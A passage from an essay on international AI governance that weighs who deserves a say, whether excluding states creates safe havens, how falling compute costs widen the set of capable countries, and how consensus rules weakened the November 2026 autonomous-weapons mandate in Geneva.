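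People have different stakes in AI development even though extinction would kill everyone, because a stake is a difference between options and some people would gain more than others if development went ahead. Suppose a life is worth 100 units, and a new AI system would bring 5 units to a person in a developer state and half a unit to a person elsewhere. These numbers are invented, and using expected values adds an assumption to the theorem, but they illustrate how the balance of risk and benefit differs between the two people.

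| Risk of extinction | Expected loss for each person | Stake of a person in a developer state | Stake of a person elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4, in favour | 0.5, against |
| 10% | 10 | 5, against | 9.5, against |
| 50% | 50 | 45, against | 49.5, against |

At low risk, people in the developer state have a much larger stake because they get most of the benefits. At 10% risk, people elsewhere have nearly twice as much at stake. The shares become nearly equal only when the danger is far greater than the benefits. A government that thinks the risk is tiny can therefore accept proportionality and still claim a larger voice, so the dispute is again about the facts in step 1.

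If the danger does dominate, voice should follow population, and India, with about 1.4 billion people, should have some 140,000 times the say of Tuvalu, with about 10,000. In the General Assembly each has one vote, so a Tuvaluan has about 140,000 times the weight of an Indian. India has about 0.5% of the votes there but roughly a sixth of the world's people. A club such as the G7 does no better by this measure, because its member countries have only about a tenth of the world's population and everyone else has no say.

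The all-affected principle supports giving every person a say much more readily than giving every state one vote. Equal votes for states need a different premise, which is that each people has a stake that does not grow with its population, such as the survival of its language and institutions. That is a plausible reason to guarantee Tuvalu a hearing, but it is harder to see how it could justify giving Tuvalu and India equal votes on a danger to every human being. Formulas that mix population with other measures raise other problems.

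No state represents people who have not been born, and extinction would prevent them from existing. If their interests counted as stakes, they would outweigh those of everyone alive today. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people several generations from now, so the all-affected principle does not require us to include them. Those who disagree need a way to choose representatives for future people, and giving every present government a seat does not provide one.

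### What a say would require

A say can be as little as a right to speak, which Fung and Gray count as a form of influence, with the United Nations as an example. Decision-makers may also have a duty to review how their choices affect outsiders. The strongest form of say is consent, as doctors seek it from patients. Häggström asks whether companies need that kind of consent from the people whose lives they risk. He replies that if each person could refuse, nobody could carry out a large project, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would stop. He also cites Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, who holds that it is wrong to call it informed consent if individuals cannot refuse.

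Häggström proposes collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a leading issue and voters understand it. He sees no sign of such elections at present. Even if they took place, they would be national, so an American election on AI could express American voters' consent to the risk but not Peruvians' consent.

Compensation, Goodin's substitute for a say, suits harms such as the Medicare breach, where the victims survive and someone can estimate the cost. It would be useless after extinction, and no company could pay it after a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions. For catastrophic risk, states must therefore have their say before the harm occurs. At a minimum, a state could claim notice of serious incidents, access to the evidence on risk and a chance to respond. None of this requires every government to meet in a single forum. *The All-Affected Principle and Global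 Political Legitimacy* argues that the places and forms of inclusion should vary between institutions.

Some governments will want a veto, and whether the principle supports one depends on what happens when states fail to agree. A veto would protect people if companies needed every state's approval to train a dangerous system. But companies may train whatever their own governments allow, and states at the UN are negotiating whether to restrain them. A state that blocks the text therefore leaves everyone exposed, including people whose governments wanted protection. The farmer's claim not to have a danger imposed on her gives no government a right to keep that danger in place. Proportionality also counts against a veto over the text, because one state could then outweigh the stakes of all the others.

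Safety measures can also harm people who had no part in making them, such as the customers who lost Fable 5. A limit on computing power might slow medical research in a country that never endangered anyone, and that country has a fair claim to be heard. But others can make up for its loss with money, exemptions or access to models, which is a reason to give it compensation instead of a veto.

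## Whether leaving states out creates safe havens

Governments also have a self-interested reason to want every state inside an agreement. A rule on frontier AI that binds only some countries may drive the activity it restricts into safe havens, the countries where the rule doesn't apply. If activity in a single haven could cause a catastrophe, the United States and China need the cooperation of states they might otherwise ignore. But a few governments could protect everyone, including people in countries that never joined, if havens lack the chips and skills to do much harm.

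### Weakest links, sums and best shots

A public good is available to everyone, whoever paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A low risk of AI catastrophe would be a public good for the whole world. Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of such a good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the supply equals the smallest contribution. For example, when neighbours each build a section of a sea wall, the lowest section determines how well they are all protected. Under the best-shot rule, the supply equals the largest contribution, and smaller contributions add nothing.

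Suppose three states contribute 9, 6 and 1 units of safety. The world gets 16 units under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the third state raises its contribution from 1 to 4, the world gets 19, 4 and 9 units respectively.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the rules to relations between states in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, as Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the same title. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, since the virus can spread again from any country where it survives. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of emissions, so Monaco can stay out with little effect. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one capable state.

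Under the weakest-link rule, one laggard can undo everyone's work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to free-ride least under this rule and most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. People have less reason to free-ride under the weakest-link rule because they also harm themselves, as a neighbour does when she neglects her section of the sea wall and floods her own house. A state that hosts dangerous AI training may reason differently, since it earns money from the activity and may think the risk negligible. Havens are therefore probably a harder problem than the one in the experiments.

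### Which states each route to harm involves

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the sum rule to shared safety standards, the weakest-link rule to monitoring in every country that develops or uses AI, and the best-shot rule to research breakthroughs. These are all kinds of safety work. To find out which states an agreement needs, it helps to ask which rule applies to each way harm could happen.

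| Route to harm | What protection depends on | States whose cooperation matters most today |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or loss of control in training | The least careful developer | The few with frontier developers or very large data centres |
| Theft of a model | The least secure copy | The same states, and any others where companies store copies |
| Misuse of a model after its release | The least careful release | Those whose companies release the strongest models |
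| Running a stolen or released model | The least policed computer | Nearly all |

Training is a weakest-link problem, or close to one, because one developer's accident could reach every country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two careful developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe and a careless one runs a 10% risk. The overall risk is 11.8% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9). Halving the careless developer's risk would cut it to 6.9%, while halving the risks of both careful ones would cut it only to 10.9%. But this matters only for countries where someone can train a model that could cause a catastrophe, so Tuvalu's joining would not make training safer.

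The risk of theft slightly increases the number of countries an agreement needs to cover. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. A thief can target the least secure copy, so every country where a company stores the weights has to protect them.

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that after such a release the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. One company in one country can therefore make a dangerous capability available everywhere, and adding more states to a treaty could not undo it. The two open-weight models that AISI tested for the study, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. China's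 participation would do more to prevent such releases than that of all the states without such developers. An American agreement could also miss open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones so far.

The case for including every state is strongest for running models, which takes far less compute than training them. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within about a year. It also describes a 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update, and the model turned these fixes into working attacks for six releases,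 at about $1,000 each. A criminal could do the same from any country whose police don't investigate such attacks, and joining a treaty would not by itself give the police the skills to do so.

A single state might still do a lot of good through research. Resources, an environmental policy magazine, uses the example of an asteroid heading for Earth to show that countries will pay for a best-shot solution when the danger is great enough. A developer state could likewise fund a technique that makes AI systems easier to control. An asteroid needs deflecting only once, but every developer would have to use the safety technique, and the least careful one might not. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that safety research often makes AI more capable, which gives states a reason to keep it from their rivals.

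### Why a few states may be enough for now

The supply chain for AI chips lets a few governments stop most potential havens from training frontier models, even without the havens' agreement. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and most of them end up in the United States. The Netherlands also has strong influence over the chain because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites this global supply chain as a reason for international agreements, because governments will probably need one another's help to check compliance. But the most important parts of the chain are in far fewer countries than the 193 that belong to the UN.

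Blomquist and colleagues give another reason for starting small. Describing AI safety as a task for all humanity may dilute the responsibility of the companies and states that cause most of the risk. They note that rules on nuclear, aviation and food safety began in individual countries or regions. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to improvements in the United States that only later contributed to international standards.

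The worst haven today would be a developer state that refused to take part. If the United States restrained its companies and China didn't, Chinese companies could continue with roughly a tenth of the world's new compute, far more than any small state could offer them. If only China signed, the United States would be an even larger haven. Universal membership doesn't solve this, since either government can join a UN body and still reject its rules.

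### How quickly other countries catch up

These arguments for a small agreement weaken as more countries gain the ability to build or run dangerous models. One way to measure how fast this happens is by how many months the best open-weight model lags behind closed models in performance.

| Who measured the lag | What they tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
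| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, two 2026 models | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is short on every measure, but it shows no clear trend. AISI's results suggest that the lag in cyber skills narrowed, while Epoch AI's general index gives a slightly longer lag in 2026 than in 2025. The lag also depends on the task. On 70 short cybersecurity problems, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

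Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that two closed American models made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports that the two institutes then tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but still well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

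These figures measure how soon a capability becomes available to download. How soon another country could train a model with that capability itself depends on the compute required, which falls as engineers find more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months, the compute needed falls nearly threefold each year, and at five months it falls a little over fivefold.

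On Epoch AI's general index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations of training. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 five months earlier with about 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as much. Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. This saves compute only if someone has already built the stronger model, so it can reduce the compute needed to copy a leading model without reducing the compute needed to build one.

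The general trend could reduce the computing power that developers in a haven need. Matching the capability of a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years at a threefold yearly gain (10^26 ÷ 27). At a sixfold gain, slightly above the range that Ho and colleagues found plausible, it would take about 4.6 × 10^23 (10^26 ÷ 216). If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, it would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in a 90-day training run.

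| Model | Operations needed | H100 chips for 90 days | Cost of the chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | $960 million |
| After three years, threefold yearly gain | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $36 million |
| After three years, sixfold yearly gain | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $4.5 million |

Few countries outside the United States and China could devote 32,000 such chips to one model, but many could find 1,200. The New York Times reported that Oxford University researchers counted 32 countries with AI data centres in 2025, and Italy's Leonardo supercomputer already has the equivalent of more than 4,000 H100s. Almost any government could buy 150, as could many universities and companies. Once 150 were enough, counting states would make little sense, because a small group could train the model inside a country that had signed the agreement, without the government's knowledge.

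This would be hard to stop with export controls. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China more than 500 times the compute of the example's 1,200 chips, according to Epoch AI's middle estimate.

The calculation understates the difficulty in some ways. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and they need data and skilled engineers. After three years, the leaders would also have moved on, so the haven's model would be behind the frontier. People who favor small agreements and people who favor large ones disagree mainly about whether that model would still be dangerous. If the danger comes mainly from the newest systems, for example because nobody has learned to control them, restraining the few states at the frontier is enough. If a certain level of skill in designing pathogens is dangerous whenever someone reaches it, havens will reach it too, and restraining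 the leaders would only delay the danger. The delay could be very valuable if countries used it to improve their vaccines and repair their software, but they would still need a wider agreement later.

### Whether companies really move

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" for AI developers moving their work to places with looser rules. There is little direct evidence about it, since few countries have strict rules on frontier AI. Taxes and shipping are older examples of the same problem, and in both, companies move their paperwork much more readily than their business.

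Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that multinational companies shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. They based this on the subsidiaries of foreign companies in low-tax countries, which report far higher profits relative to wages than local firms do. Most of the factories and staff had stayed elsewhere. Similarly, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over 40% of the world's shipping capacity, but most of it belongs to owners in countries such as Greece, China and Japan.

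An AI company can't move a huge data centre as easily as a shipowner changes flags. It would have to find land, chips and a great deal of electricity, and persuade its engineers to move or work remotely. But renting a data centre abroad is nearly as easy as changing flags. Chinese companies already do this on a large scale, because of American limits on chip exports rather than to escape safety rules. Their example makes it plausible that some developers would rent abroad to avoid a costly safety rule.

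One remedy is to apply rules to companies wherever they operate. More than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. If a haven charges less, other countries can collect the difference, so the haven's consent matters much less. Ports can similarly inspect any foreign ship, and major shipping treaties bar them from treating ships from non-member countries more favourably. The United States could likewise apply its safety rules to American developers wherever they rent compute.

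A powerful state can still weaken such a system. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main rules that let other countries collect the missing tax. So far the greatest threat to the minimum tax has come from the United States rather than from a small island, and a rule on frontier AI could have the same problem.

### Closing havens from outside

Members of an agreement can also make it expensive for others to stay out. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop trading in these substances with countries that had not joined. Anomaly explains that once enough countries belonged, staying out became costly and each member could be more confident that others would not undercut it. Every UN member state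 eventually joined. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries, which gave the rest a reason to leave the work to them.

Anomaly doubts that the trade measures were the whole explanation, because companies had cheap substitutes for CFCs but not for fossil fuels. The measures penalized countries that refused to join, but Montreal also made joining much easier for developing countries by giving them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

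William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) models how large a penalty must be to get countries to join a climate agreement. The model divides the world into 15 regions. Club members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, no stable coalition cuts emissions by much more than its members would have cut them anyway. A tariff of a few per cent brings in most regions when the carbon price is $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton even a 10% tariff does not hold a large club together. The penalty has to outweigh what a country gains by staying out, and for AI this gain could be very large if a government expects an unrestricted system to transform its economy or its army.

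In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a new international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting its standards for supervising AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries chips. The model resembles the Financial Action Task Force's assessments of countries' controls on money laundering. It could start before every state joined, and the prospect of losing markets would give the others a reason to follow.

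But it would be hard to tell which goods to refuse. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a shirt bears no trace of the AI system that planned its production. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had a similar problem with products made using CFCs but not containing them, and concluded in 1993 that banning their import was not feasible. Trade penalties might persuade a government that wants to sell AI services, but they would have little effect on a terrorist group, or on a state that wants a model for its armed forces. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it leaves military AI to other agreements.

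The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. In November 2025, its governance team published a stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would supply no AI chips to non-members, and could act against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

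The limits are low because compute is becoming more productive. Training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the proposed maximum. At the threefold yearly gain in the example above, a capability that now needs 10^26 operations would fit under the limit after about four years, and at the sixfold gain it would fit after about two and a half. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Under the earlier assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so small owners could keep their chips without much risk.

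A treaty this strict would need many more countries than one that covered only the largest data centres. Universities and companies in much of the world have clusters of more than 16 chips, and members cannot inspect the clusters without local permission unless they are willing to use force. Many of the governments that would have to give permission have no frontier developer and see AI as a route out of poverty. Blomquist and colleagues expect developing countries to object if safety rules delay their access to the technology, much as they feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. A threat to withhold chips might get these governments to sign, but inspections would depend on their active help. In return, the developer states would probably have to provide something like the Montreal fund, in money or in access to AI.

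## How consensus rules weaken texts

A treaty that relies on so many governments needs them to agree on its wording, and UN forums usually do this by consensus. The chair asks whether any delegation objects to a text and, if none does, declares it adopted without a vote. Supporters value consensus because it keeps powerful states in the negotiations. Critics reply that it gives a veto to whichever government wants the least, so the text ends up no stronger than that government will accept.

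### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Unanimity requires every state to agree, while consensus requires only that no state objects. Under the World Trade Organization's version of the rule, only members present at the meeting can object. A government that dislikes a text can also let it pass and state its reservations afterwards. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a first-hand South Korean report on weapons talks in Geneva in 2026, quotes a Chilean delegate as saying that consensus was not unanimity but a way of building common ground. The report adds that a single objection can still halt the process, so drafters look first for harmless wording that every state can accept.

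In a vote, a majority (or two-thirds of the members) can adopt a text over the objections of the rest. Even when the General Assembly is seeking consensus, any member can ask for a vote, so an objector bargains knowing that it may lose. Where the rules don't allow a vote, the objector and everyone else know that the text cannot be adopted without the objector's agreement.

### A model of the least willing state

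A simple model shows how much consensus can weaken a text. Suppose N states are choosing how strict a text should be, from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (the strictest rule anyone proposes), and each state objects to anything stricter than it prefers. Their preferences are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under consensus, the strictest text that can pass matches the lowest of the N preferences. The probability that all of them exceed x is (1 − x)^N, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an expected strictness of 1/(N + 1). Under majority rule, the text can be as strict as the middle state prefers, which is about 0.5 whatever the number of states.

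Consensus also makes it hard to pass a text that nearly everyone supports. If each state accepts a text with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all N states accept it is 0.99^N.

| Size of forum | Expected strictness under consensus | Probability that all accept, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 states (the G7) | 0.125 | 0.93 |
| 38 states (the OECD in 2025) | 0.026 | 0.68 |
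| 128 states (the weapons convention described below) | 0.008 | 0.28 |
| 193 states (the UN) | 0.005 | 0.14 |

For a forum of 193 states to have an even chance of adopting the text, each one would have to accept it with a probability of about 0.996.

Most of the loss in strictness comes from the consensus rule rather than the number of members. In a forum of seven, replacing majority rule with consensus lowers the expected strictness from 0.5 to 0.125. Enlarging the forum from seven to 193 lowers it by only another 0.12, because it is already low. A club that decides by consensus, as the G7 and the OECD do, therefore has much the same weakness as the UN. If the least willing state already belongs to the club, admitting all the others does not weaken the text.

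Real negotiations differ from the model in several ways, some of which make agreement easier. States' preferences are correlated, for example. The G77 and China, with more than 130 countries, often negotiate from a single position. If they decided as one, a forum of 193 would behave like one with about 60 members, and the probability in the last row of the table would rise from 0.14 to about 0.55. Part of the difficulty would move inside the coalition, which would first have to find a position that suits its own least willing members.

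Governments can also change what others will accept. Rich states can offer money, as they did through the Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries, or a concession on another issue, such as trade, in return for not objecting on AI. Few governments like to object alone, so a lone objector may give way, particularly if it depends on the others for aid or security. These methods work better on small states than on Russia or the United States.

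Other omissions make consensus look better than it is. A government can hold out for a concession by pretending to be less willing than it is, or object for an unrelated purpose. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for a meeting on conventional weapons only if the others restricted the participation of observers, so delegates had to meet informally.

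States that want stronger rules sometimes object to a text too. In 2021 India and Cuba in particular objected to most of a draft expert report on autonomous weapons, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, and the Belgian chair had to issue it as his own summary. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists Cuba among 40 countries then calling for new law on these weapons, so Cuba may have found the draft too weak.

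### The weapons conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or hit soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Any state may join it, and 128 have. Since 2014 its members have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. These weapons need not contain frontier AI, but the talks are the UN's longest attempt to agree on limits for any kind of AI. The members decide by consensus and cannot hold a vote if they fail to agree.

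A group of government experts on autonomous weapons finished a non-binding report in September 2026, after three years of work. Campaigners told Reuters that states had substantially diluted it in the last hours (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). Some of the dilution was in the word order. The draft had referred to "human judgment and control", but the United States, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted to put control first, OhmyNews reports. An Egyptian delegate objected that a state could then claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to a machine. The final text kept the American order, though Ireland and Norway won a sentence requiring people to exercise judgment however they exercise control. By then a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots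 ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which could authorise such negotiations, opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the talks continued informally to get around its veto, according to a Politico report relayed in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

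Counts of the states that wanted binding rules range from 95 to just over 100, more than two-thirds of the 128. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted. The accounts conflict on France and Germany. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), published as the conference opened, lists both among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. By the end of the week, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of The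 Guardian's reporting.

The most detailed account of the drafting is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but other reports agree with him about the disputed words. He describes how the mandate changed as the majority tried to bring Russia and the United States on board:

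| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", later without the presumption |
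| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". According to rumors among delegates, the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Such a claim is hard to check and useful to a negotiator. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states seeking rules had softened their positions for fear of leaving with nothing.

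The conference ended shortly before 5:00 on Saturday 21 November. The government experts now have two years to develop the instrument and will recommend its legal form.

These events show that the number of members was not the main cause of the mandate's weakness. A small club of the leading military powers would have included the United States and probably Russia, the two states that did most to weaken it. The G7 also decides by consensus, and at least the United States, Britain and Japan resisted binding rules, so it would not have adopted a treaty mandate either.

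Russia's membership did have a downside, however. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, looked for a way to reach a common text. Without Russia, the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions" might have survived, even if the legal status had stayed open. Including Russia could be harder to justify in talks on frontier AI. Russia makes and uses the weapons that the CCW is discussing, so a rule it had not joined would leave a large gap. It has no leading frontier AI developer, but in a consensus forum of 193 states it could block a text that the United States and China had both accepted.

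### Progress or postponement

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Thöni told AFP that it was a big step for the major military powers to agree to work towards an instrument at all, according to The Standard's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*. Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was still open. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she also acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement concluded by the end of 2026.

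The earlier mandates give this reading some support. In 2021 the members told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they told them to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). In 2026 the task became the instrument itself, with a deadline. The verb "elaborate" is no stronger than it was in 2021, but its object is more definite.

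The outcome was also stronger than the least willing states had asked for. The United States had wanted five years of work on optional guidelines and accepted two years of work on an instrument that might be binding. The simple model, in which the result can never exceed the lowest preference, does not account for this. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

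Critics think the progress is nearly worthless because the question of legal status remains open. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Løvold argues that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because either can veto any later step towards binding rules within the CCW. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had backed negotiations the month before in a General Assembly committee, where consensus wasn't needed.

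The critics are right that the mandate does not oblige any state to change how it builds or uses weapons. Another objection can also stop the next step. The organizers can reasonably claim that the process moved forward, but whether this matters depends on the text the experts produce in 2028.

The lesson for frontier AI is limited. Introducing an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg distinguishes the diplomacy of military AI from that of AI governance more broadly. Some opponents of new weapons rules argued in Geneva that the laws of war already cover the problem, but no comparable body of international law exists for loss of control over a civilian model. Governments might also give up less by restraining a company than by restraining their own army, though that difference shrinks if they come to see frontier AI as a military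 asset.

### Whether breadth costs depth

Beyond weapons talks, political scientists have studied whether agreements with more members demand less of them. They define an agreement's "depth" as how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise do.

Scholars had pointed out that states comply with most of their treaties, even without punishment for breaking them. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that this may only show how little the treaties require, since a state easily keeps a promise to do what it was going to do anyway. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states can gain more by cheating on them. All 128 members of the CCW could comply perfectly with a mandate to "elaborate", but their compliance would not show whether they had restrained themselves.

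*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three authors, uses a formal model to compare a body that admits every state at the start with one that begins with the states most willing to cooperate and admits others over time. The gradual approach can lead to deeper cooperation, because the reluctant states are not there when the first members set the terms.

In a hypothetical example, five states that decide by consensus prefer a strictness of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. If all five write the rule together, they get 0.1. If the first three begin alone, they get 0.7. If the benefits of membership then persuade the fourth state to accept 0.7 while the fifth still refuses, the result is four members at 0.7 instead of five at 0.1. This is a large improvement for climate change, but it does much less for the safety of AI training if the fifth state has a frontier developer.

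Michael Gilligan questioned whether many agreements face this trade-off in his 2004 article *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* He traced it to the assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. If members can commit to different levels, a reluctant newcomer can add a small promise without reducing anyone else's. Trade agreements work this way, since each country has its own list of maximum tariffs. In the example above, the five states could promise 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1.

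Setting different levels of duty for different states helps with frontier AI, because most states have no frontier developer and would have little to promise about training. An agreement could put detailed duties on the United States and China and light ones on nearly everyone else. But this doesn't solve the problem of a developer state that is reluctant to accept its duties. Consensus could also weaken the agreement if every state had to approve the whole package, including other states' duties.

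Thomas Bernauer, Anna Kalbhenn, Vally Koubi and Gabriele Spilker tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013). They treated depth as several separate features of a treaty and examined how each was related to the number of countries that joined. Treaties with more specific obligations had lower participation, as the trade-off predicts, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. Treaties that offered assistance to members attracted substantially more of them, and procedures for settling disputes also tended to raise participation. They concluded that governments do not necessarily need to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

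That is the best evidence against the view that broad membership requires shallow commitments, but it does not test what happened in Geneva. The researchers could only study treaties that exist, so their data leave out negotiations that never produced one and strict drafts that states weakened before adoption. They measured whether countries joined, not whether they changed their behaviour. A country may also worry less about inspectors at a chemical plant than about inspectors in its most valuable data centres. Their finding about specific obligations is the least encouraging for frontier AI, since an exact limit on computing power is a highly specific obligation.

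### What consensus buys

Diplomats who defend consensus argue that a strict rule is of little use if the states it should restrain have left. When the CCW's 2021 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, some of them warned that a ban would achieve little if only countries that made no autonomous weapons joined it, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Because consensus gives every state a veto, a powerful government can join the talks without fearing that a majority will impose a rule on it. Its experts stay involved, and it may change its mind later.

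Consensus has produced a real prohibition at least once in the same forum. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, and China, Russia and the United States all later joined that protocol. Armies had not come to rely on such lasers, so they gave up little by accepting the ban. The members have not banned another type of weapon since. Antena 3 relays the claim that the convention has produced no new weapons law at all in those 30 years, but members adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. Consensus seems to work best before powerful states have much at stake in a technology, and for autonomous weapons that time has probably passed. Frontier AI may be in a worse position, since American companies and investors have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to it.

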